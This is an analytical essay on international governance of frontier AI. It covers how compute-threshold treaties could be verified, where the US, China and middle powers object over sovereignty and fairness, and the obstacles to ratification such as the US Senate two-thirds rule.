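Inspection is much more dangerous for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. If it is used almost everywhere, inspectors examining one application are more likely to discover secrets about others.

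They applied these variables to 24 military technologies, some of which moved between categories over time. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships: agreements that relied on intelligence instead of inspectors |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953: a ban without a verification system |

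Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted inspections of both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were mostly in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from large, well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits that each could check by national technical means, such as its own satellites.

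Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit for this agreement to better satellites. The two explanations are compatible. If better satellites were decisive, governments should invest in monitoring AI, but if the change in the missiles mattered more, they should also look for ways to make permitted and forbidden AI work look different.

Biotechnology is especially hard to inspect because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting the factory around it may expose valuable trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing verification system, and negotiations on a protocol to create one failed in 2001. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls.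 He thinks the nature of the technology made these political disputes harder to settle.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have the same combination of problems as biotechnology. An inspector might need to examine a system's inner workings to tell whether its purpose was military, and states would refuse because similar AI will be in so many weapons and products. They call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable". But this prediction goes beyond their data, since AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied. Their rules exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

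Their prediction is also about military AI, whereas a compute threshold would apply to every large training run. An inspector therefore wouldn't need to know whether a run had a military purpose, but would need to tell one large run from many small jobs, and training from the everyday use of finished models.

An AI data centre falls somewhere between a missile silo and a fermenter in distinguishability. A large one is visible from its size and power use, but an outside observer can't easily tell what its chips are doing. It is close to biotechnology in integration. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

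### What a monitor of a training run would see

Suppose a treaty required states to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations and let a monitor check the declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys how this could work. So does *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews.

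Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work. The monitor must confirm that a declared run used the model, data and code that the state reported. It must also account for the other chips in known data centres and look for undeclared data centres.

A monitor can account for chips partly by arithmetic. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million. If the monitor can confirm that 60 million were used for smaller jobs, only 12 million remain, about a sixth of what the run needs. The monitor would have to add up these remainders across sites and months.

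Scher and Thiergart would find undeclared chips by following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track. But millions already exist, and nobody has kept a central record of them.

According to Daley, such monitoring would reveal how quickly the host state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to training processes. It also thinks the United States has no incentive to accept international limits, so better inspections might remove only China's objection.

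The methods in the table differ in how much they would disclose and how soon they could be ready.

| Method | What the monitor could check | Likely disclosure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and visits to data centres | Number and location of declared chips | Sites and computing capacity | Possible now with enough access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently train one large model together | Little about code or data | Minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
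| Repeating part of a declared job | That the job matches its description | Code and data, unless both sides trust the computers used | Needs a jointly trusted data centre (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work explains the chips' total activity | Patterns of use | Unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Potentially very little, if the device keeps the data confidential | Needs development and security testing (Baker and colleagues) |
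| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip did | Potentially very little, if the analysis is confidential | Unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges (Baker and colleagues) |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know | Anything that staff reveal | Little preparation, but uncertain effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |

Slow connections are attractive because the monitor would not need to see any code. In one version, the chips within each group of 128 have fast links to each other but very slow links outside the group. The slow links could carry a finished model's text answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. The monitor would still need to visit the data centre to check the connections.

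Another proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could check that the chip's memory matches the declared work without showing the contents to the monitor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They estimate that a version that only reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. In November 2024 they estimated that secure location features built into the chips themselves were at least two years away. That period has now passed, but the estimate assumed that developers would do the work.

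Scher and Thiergart believe states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do it very soon, although they say most of the methods they studied need years of research. Inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology. But governments would have to grant a lot of access, and Coe and Vaynman's model gives them a reason not to.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblowers could provide some assurance sooner, but they protect secrets less well than a device that reports only whether a run complied.

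An older instrument, a radiation detector used under the INF Treaty, did something close to this. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how it measured neutrons to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, so inspectors could check for the banned one without taking it apart. They argue that no comparable measurement can reveal whether an AI system will cause harm. A compute threshold would require only a count of operations, which is much closer to a physical measurement than a judgement about danger is. But the count would miss the improvements in data and algorithms that Finke expects.

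### Better monitoring and the meaning of "adequate"

New monitoring technology can also make agreement harder. Daley argues that the AI tools that help a monitor detect a forbidden run would also help it infer secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of brief compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases, the reports might reveal when the laboratory will finish its next model. The host must also consider what a rival could later learn from stored records with better tools.

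A host that fears this will share less, which leaves the monitor less certain and gives it a reason to ask for more access. In the numerical example, if a new tool made detection easier but raised the value of the leaked information from 0.8*t* to 2*t*, the two states could have agreed before they had the tool but not afterwards.

Daley doesn't measure this effect, and the INF sensor shows that a new instrument can make agreement easier. A tool's effect on agreement depends on whether it improves detection more than it increases exposure. Daley would therefore let the host check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it "remains conjecture" whether this could work against a hostile state.

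Even if monitoring exposed no secrets, governments would still have to decide how much detection is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed some inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

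Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 suspicious tremors occurred each year, that inspectors chose which to visit at random, and that a visit always exposed a test. A state that carried out one secret test a year for three years would face a 39% chance of getting caught with three inspections a year and a 73% chance with seven. A seismologist could calculate these chances but not determine whether 39% was enough, because that depends on how much damage three secret tests would do and how much a government fears foreign inspectors.

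The two governments also disagreed about other things, including how the inspections would work, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Daley takes a broader lesson from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Scientists can say what their instruments will miss, but politicians decide how much risk is tolerable, so whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement. In the test-ban debate, opponents emphasised the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how difficult cheating would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

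A compute threshold would lead to the same argument. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared run the monitor must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Someone who opposed the treaty for other reasons could always demand a higher standard, and meeting it would usually require more intrusive inspections.

Daley suggests starting with an easier bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs without limiting them. Each would get warning of the other's progress. The bargain would appeal most if both governments feared surprise and expected any lead to be temporary. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

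He also recommends that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they settle their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group's work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI is developing too quickly for governments to take that long again.

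## Objections over sovereignty and unequal terms

Some governments would object to an AI treaty even if they trusted every party to keep it and inspections revealed no secrets. They care about who would write the rules and who would benefit from them. The United States mostly objects to giving an international body authority over AI. Many countries without frontier AI worry more that a treaty would keep them behind, and China raises both concerns.

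### The Paris refusals

The United States and Britain declined to sign the non-binding "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" in Paris in February 2025. Its supporters agreed on broad priorities, such as making AI more accessible to poorer countries, avoiding concentration in the AI market and coordinating international governance.

Vice-President Vance's speech at the summit is the closest thing to an official American explanation. He said excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that his government wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard". He also complained about foreign rules on American technology companies, including the EU's laws on online content and data protection. These are objections to regulation in general, but the Paris statement did not regulate any company.

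In his speech, Vance also objected on free-speech grounds. He said AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the United States would not let American AI become a tool of authoritarian censorship. He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online, but not that they should stop adults from reading opinions that officials consider misinformation. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a related argument a year later. He warned that regulation in the name of safety could centralise power and even lead to "tyrannical control", the Slovak news agency SITA reported in *Washington odmieta globálne riadenie umelej inteligencie*.

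The strength of this objection depends on what a treaty covers. If a treaty required developers to suppress "disinformation", governments that censor their own citizens could use it to demand censorship abroad. A limit on the size of training runs would not restrict what a model may write, so it would raise the same concern only if some authority licensed large runs and could attach conditions about a model's answers.

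Britain gave different reasons. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. If those were the real reasons, Britain might have signed a more specific text. But Britain was also absent at the launch of a September 2026 call for testing and verification of frontier AI, so a more specific text may not have been enough.

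### American opposition to global governance

The American position has been consistent since Paris. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In the same remarks he called existential risk an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, from the American think tank CSIS. A government with these views was unlikely to sign the Paris statement, which had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title.

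In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) appealed to self-government, arguing that AI governance must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people", "and so it must be local". He added, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Yet the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. In September 2026, it also joined a consensus statement by the innovation ministers of the G20, a group of major economies. China's representatives joined too, and the ministers agreed on "pro-innovation policy", according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). So the United States does accept joint texts on AI if it likes their content and they create no authority over it.

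Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, a day after President Trump addressed the General Assembly. He said that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, and that Americans' own representatives would regulate on their behalf, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Yeni Şafak's *US rejects globalist AI controls at UN Security Council* reports that he supported international dialogue but warned that it must not "drift towards global governance". Earlier in the session, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the Council for international cooperation on AI's risks.

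Trump went further on 19 November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (his abbreviation for super intelligence), according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

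These statements combine an objection to foreign authority with an objection to restraint. There is a serious democratic argument for the first. American voters couldn't remove the officials of a world regulator the way they can remove their own legislators. This matters most if a majority of states could add new rules over American objections.

The sovereignty objection matters much less for a treaty with fixed duties that each party carries out through its own laws. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the World Court, held in its 1923 *Wimbledon* judgment that entering into international agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. A state that accepts a limit in return for a rival's limit uses its sovereignty to get something it could not get alone. The treaty would still bind later voters who might disagree with it, but only until a government they elected withdrew.

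The usual reply to the sovereignty argument is that national rules can't stop harm that starts abroad. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* gives the example of a pandemic caused by a weapon that someone in another country designed with AI. This shows that a government may need other governments to act, but not that they need a world regulator, because they could agree on identical national laws instead.

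The US government partly accepts the need for cooperation, although Trump's words in Shenzhen were more absolute. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the government was talking to allies about joint responses to some national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, though neither government put this in a written statement.

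An objection to restraint itself is much harder to meet, because changing who runs the treaty won't persuade a government that believes any limit on frontier training would do its country more harm than good.

### China's support for rules made at the UN

China's official position sounds almost opposite to the American one. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. It also claimed an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) draws the same contrast, describing China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

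China also has its own institution, WAICO, the new organisation for AI cooperation. In November 2025 Xi said such a body could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). In July 2026 he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and offered to help developing countries build their abilities. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

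None of these proposals would slow Chinese developers. Beijing usually presents the development of AI as a right and opposes foreign measures that hold its own industry back. In summer 2026, Xi said that AI should always be under human control and called for more laws, technological monitoring and early warning, Daily Sabah reports. But a government can do all of that without showing foreign inspectors anything. If Chatham House is right that China cannot accept outside access to model weights or training processes, it can sincerely support UN rules on AI and still reject the checks that a limit on frontier training would need.

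China also has practical reasons to prefer the UN. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority, and China can win their support with offers of technology and training. The United States would have less control there than in a small group of allies. Each government's favoured forum therefore suits its interests, so it is hard to tell whether either government's arguments about fairness reflect principle or self-interest.

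### The nuclear bargain and a frozen ranking

Countries without frontier AI might fear that the leading countries will use safety as a pretext to stop others from catching up. They most likely have in mind the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968.

The NPT sets different terms for the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty does not require them to give up their weapons by any deadline. All other parties promise never to acquire such weapons, and they accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

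In return, the states without nuclear weapons received two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and says that parties able to help them develop it must do so. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

Many of these states think the nuclear powers broke the second promise. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty entered into force in 1970, and about 70,000 by 1986. The total has since fallen to roughly 12,000, which the nuclear powers can fairly cite as progress, but all five still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

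Developing countries also objected to limits on peaceful nuclear technology. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales, and developing countries argued that the restrictions undermined Article IV. India had refused to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections, giving a state outside the treaty a benefit that others had accepted inspections to obtain.

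About 190 states joined the NPT anyway, so unequal terms don't always keep states out. One reason they joined is that a country without nuclear weapons gains a lot if its neighbours don't acquire them either. That reason would be much weaker for an AI treaty that restrained only the states behind in AI. If the main danger comes from the most capable models, Kenya would gain little from a promise by Tanzania not to train one, and would need restraint from the United States and China instead.

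Whether an AI treaty would freeze the ranking depends on its design, for these countries as for China. Suppose a country's largest training run so far used 10²⁴ operations, which takes 1,000 advanced chips about a month. A worldwide ban on runs above 10²⁶ would let the country's runs grow a hundredfold. If its largest run doubled every six months, it would reach the limit in just over three years. A freeze at present sizes would keep the country's largest run at a hundredth of that limit. A licensing system that allowed only established developers to train above 10²⁶ would be worse still, because the leaders could keep extending their lead.

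Even an equal limit would leave the leading countries with their existing models, their skilled staff and most of the world's advanced chips. But most countries could not afford a frontier training run even without a treaty, and the gap would then probably widen. The more important question for them is whether they would have access to the models that others build.

A promise of access would be harder to rely on than a promise of nuclear technology. A country that has built a reactor can run it for decades, but a country that uses a foreign model over the internet can lose it overnight if the owner closes the account. Users of an open model keep their copies, so they can't be cut off this way, but nobody could recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a broad treaty that would go beyond access and seek a fair distribution of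 the income from AI, which would be a much larger concession than anything in Article IV.

### Dependence on American or Chinese technology

Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no leading AI industry, have a reason to want international rules because they depend on foreign technology and are already affected by decisions made in Washington. India, for example, had no vote on two US decisions about AI exports. The Biden administration's "diffusion framework" of January 2025 restricted exports of AI technology and put India in what Kratsios called the "second tier", and Trump then repealed it, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

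American officials have a different idea of sovereignty. Kratsios said in New Delhi that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country, and that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology". In a speech reported in Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, as an alternative to building every part of the supply chain at home. They are probably right about the cost of self-sufficiency. But CSIS notes that the US government also wants other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. A country that followed this advice would avoid a global regulator but depend on American companies and export officials.

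The same dependence may also discourage a country from joining a treaty. A government that needs American chips has to consider how Washington would react if it supported rules Washington opposes, and one that relies on cheap Chinese models has to consider Beijing's reaction. Some governments try to keep both options open. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026 and supported the Nordic call for control of frontier AI two months later. Others invest in their own AI industries. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI company, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

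### The September 2026 call

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

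Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA. The comparison is ambitious, because the leaders have not yet agreed on any thresholds or inspection powers. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call has no legal force and does not create the institution.

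There were 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch, according to the Finnish presidency's release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and two leaders from Finland. The other countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent.

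It is unclear how many have joined since. A day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a total of 21 countries and the Commission. One more country may have joined, or Finland may have been counted twice.

France backed a separate text on 9 November, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Canada and Bahrain signed it too, along with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). Global News also lists Japan. The signatories promised to take a common approach to managing risk, share more information and give early warning of serious incidents. American companies were willing to sign an international text on AI safety while their government stayed out, though the text was voluntary.

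The September call shows that countries on several continents want international oversight of frontier AI. It is weaker evidence that they would pay for it, because American and Chinese companies would bear most of the direct cost of the testing these countries ask for.

China's absence is more informative than America's, which was predictable. The call includes much that Beijing says it wants, such as a UN process and wider access to AI's benefits. Verification is the most obvious part it might dislike. But China may also have stayed out because European leaders drafted the text, or because it preferred its own organisation, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean it rejects every UN institution for AI.

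### Objections that a different text could meet

Negotiators could meet several of these objections by changing the text, although each change would leave something unresolved.

| Objection | Change that might meet it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: the Paris text was vague and weak on security | Specific duties on security | Britain's absence from the September call |
| United States: a foreign body would make rules for Americans | Fixed duties under national law, with no power for a majority to add more | Opposition to limits of any kind |
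| United States: safety rules could lead to censorship | A clause that excludes the content of models' answers | Distrust of how officials would use other powers |
| China: small groups of rich states write the rules | Open negotiations at the UN | American distrust of the UN |
| China: outsiders would see its models | Checks on chips and data centres that don't expose weights | Less certainty about compliance |
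| States without frontier AI: a treaty would freeze the ranking | One limit for everyone, and access to technology on fixed dates | The leaders' existing advantages |

Trump's opposition to "anything to control and stifle" AI is the only position here that, read literally, rules out every binding limit. For the United States to accept one, his government would have to change its mind about the value of restraint or be replaced. China is more open to a treaty because it accepts the idea of international rules. But it would still block a treaty on frontier training if it refused both a slowdown and any checks that other states found convincing.

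Some of the changes also conflict. Countries without frontier AI would have the most influence in a permanent institution where each state had one vote, but that is also the kind of institution the United States would be least likely to join. A short treaty between the United States and China, with equal limits and no new institution, would avoid most of the American objection to foreign authority. But it would leave other countries with no say in the rules, which many of them already complain about.

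## Why a signature may not lead to ratification

A government can drop its own objections to a treaty and sign it, but still fail to ratify it because people at home object. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. More than two years later, the list of ratifications contained only the EU.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

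Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At one level, governments bargain with each other over a text, and at the other, each government needs the approval of groups at home. These groups sometimes approve by a formal vote, but an army, a ministry or an industry may also be able to block an agreement without one. A country's "win-set" is the set of texts that would gain enough support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two countries can agree only on a text that is in both win-sets.

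A higher approval threshold shrinks the win-set, the range of treaties that could be ratified. Suppose negotiators can set an AI treaty's strictness anywhere from 1 (very weak) to 100 (very strict), and each of 100 senators has a different limit. The most hostile senator accepts only a treaty at level 1, the next accepts anything up to level 2, and so on. A treaty at level 50 would then get 51 votes. Suppose also that the other country considers anything below level 40 too weak to sign.

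| Votes required | Strictest text that could pass | Texts both countries would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 40 to 50 |
| 60 | 41 | 40 and 41 |
| 67 | 34 | None |

A high threshold can also help a negotiator. If the other country would settle for level 30, a 51-vote rule allows any level from 30 to 50, while a 67-vote rule allows only 30 to 34, which is close to what the doubtful senators want. During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

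A government's warning that its legislature may reject a treaty also gives other countries a reason to hesitate. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its promise, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get the promise approved at home. Other governments may find it hard to tell which has happened, and a government that regrets a deal has an incentive to blame its legislature. A negotiator who doubts that the other side can ratify the treaty will demand more in return for signing.

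Putnam also expects win-sets to be smaller in countries that lose little if talks fail. He names the United States as an example, because it is more self-sufficient than most countries. On AI, Americans will expect to lose little without a treaty if they think their country's lead is secure, but a lot if they fear a disaster that would hit every country.

### The US Senate and the test-ban treaty

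The US president sends a signed treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. If the committee declines to act, the treaty stays with it from one Congress to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the treaty reaches the full Senate, a simple majority can attach conditions, but final approval requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting. That means 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so 34 can block a treaty, or 31 if only 90 vote.

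Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so a treaty normally needs votes from both. If the Senate consents, the president then decides whether to ratify. Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements* that the president can ratify only by accepting the Senate's conditions, some of which may also need the other countries' agreement.

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Only four Republicans voted for it, and one Democrat, Robert Byrd, voted "present", according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999).

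Opponents of the test ban treaty argued that monitors might miss very small explosions, and that the United States might one day need tests to be sure its ageing warheads still worked. Yet most Republican senators wanted the country to continue its own moratorium on testing, and thought the Senate could approve a test ban in future, according to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). They were willing to go without tests, at least for now, but did not want a treaty to require it.

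Partisanship probably mattered too. Salon's *Nuclear spanking* (1999) says that Republican leaders, who were barely on speaking terms with Clinton, used the vote to embarrass him. Vice-President Al Gore accused senators of choosing "partisanship over statesmanship", and noted that four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had endorsed the treaty. But a wish to humiliate Clinton doesn't explain every vote against the treaty. Leading members of both parties had tried to postpone the decision, probably until 2001, and the attempt failed only on the day of the vote.

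Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite this defeat when they discuss the two-thirds rule, but the treaty would also have failed under a simple majority. The rule mattered more before the vote, when Democrats realised they would never find 67 senators and tried to delay the vote. The rule may also have made it easier for wavering Republicans to follow their party, since their votes were unlikely to change the result.

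An AI treaty could meet the same response. Senators might support American companies testing their models and reporting incidents voluntarily, but refuse to make this a treaty obligation. Other countries would then benefit from these practices but couldn't count on them continuing after the next election.

### Executive agreements

US presidents make most international commitments without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Treaties approved by the Senate account for less than 7% of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. The other kinds of agreement differ in who must approve them and whether they bind the country.

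| Form | Approval in the United States | Binding under international law? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty (in the American sense) | Two-thirds of senators voting | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses; ending a Senate debate usually takes 60 votes | Yes |
| Agreement made by the president alone | The president, within existing powers | Yes |
| Non-binding instrument | The president | No |

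How useful these alternatives are for AI depends on what an agreement requires. A president could probably agree to exchange warnings about AI incidents without Congress's approval. A cap on private training runs would be harder. Unless existing law allowed it, the government could not punish a company for exceeding the cap until Congress passed a new law. A president who avoided needing 67 senators to approve a treaty might therefore still need 60 senators and a majority of the House of Representatives to pass that law.

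A new president can also easily abandon an agreement that a predecessor made alone. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political agreement, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the negotiators chose this form to avoid the Senate. Trump left the deal in 2018. If Congress has passed a law to carry out an agreement, companies would still have to obey that law after a president left the agreement, unless Congress repealed the law or the law itself depended on the agreement.

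A two-thirds Senate vote doesn't guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. The Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019. But such a vote shows that both parties supported the treaty at the time, which probably makes a later withdrawal less likely.

Trade policy offers a compromise. In the 1960s, American negotiators promised to abolish a method of valuing imports that raised some tariffs, but Congress refused to do so. To reassure trading partners, Congress passed a law in 1974 that guaranteed an up-or-down vote on future trade deals. The law also created committees through which industries advised the negotiators. Putnam explains that the committees also taught industries what trade-offs their demands involved. Congress could do something similar for AI before talks began. China would then know that senators couldn't rewrite the text, although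 they could still reject it.

### How China decides

China's constitution gives the power to approve important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature. The committee doesn't defy the Communist Party's leadership, so the bargaining takes place before a treaty reaches it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute China's delays in ratifying to strategic calculation and to negotiation among the foreign ministry, the military and the ministries responsible for the treaty's subject.

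China's ministries and armed forces would probably disagree about a limit on frontier training. The foreign ministry could use the treaty to improve China's standing abroad. The ministries for science and industry would worry about slowing a sector they are supposed to develop. The armed forces, which answer to the Party's Central Military Commission and not to the government's ministries, would have the most to lose from inspections. The Party's top leaders can overrule all of them, but outsiders rarely see these disagreements and may not know how firm a Chinese position is.

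China's record suggests that the leadership's wishes matter more than the ratification procedure. By November 2026, four months after the signing ceremony in Shanghai, China said it had ratified the agreement on its own AI organisation. But it signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 and still hasn't ratified it, although no hostile legislature is blocking ratification. The leadership has chosen to delay, perhaps because it is waiting for the United States to ratify first or wants to be free to test again.

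This affects how China negotiates. Putnam points out that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't easily claim that people at home would reject a concession. They should also find it easier to deliver what they promise. But the same concentration of power would let the leadership abandon a treaty without winning a public vote.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September. It gained ten signatories that day, including the United States, Britain and the EU. Albania became the 21st on 15 June 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The signatories are 15 of the Council's 46 members, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately.

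The EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 was the first of the required five, but it doesn't count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members. Unless more states sign, those three must come from among Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and 11 smaller countries.

Several websites wrongly say that the convention is already in force. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) lists Britain, France and Norway among the states that have ratified, and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. But France hasn't signed on its own behalf. A Council of Europe leaflet (2026) gives totals of 21 signatories and one ratification, which match the Dutch list. Later claims can be checked against the official record kept by the Council's treaty office.

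The convention gives governments a lot of freedom. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. Norway chose to apply the duties and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU will apply the duties through its AI Act.

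Parties also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for security and for most private activity to limit the convention's effect. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* calls the choice parties have over companies a "get-out clause".

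A state could therefore ratify without slowing its AI developers or letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Rivalry and secrecy, which explain much of the resistance to limits on frontier AI, are weak explanations for the delay in ratification.

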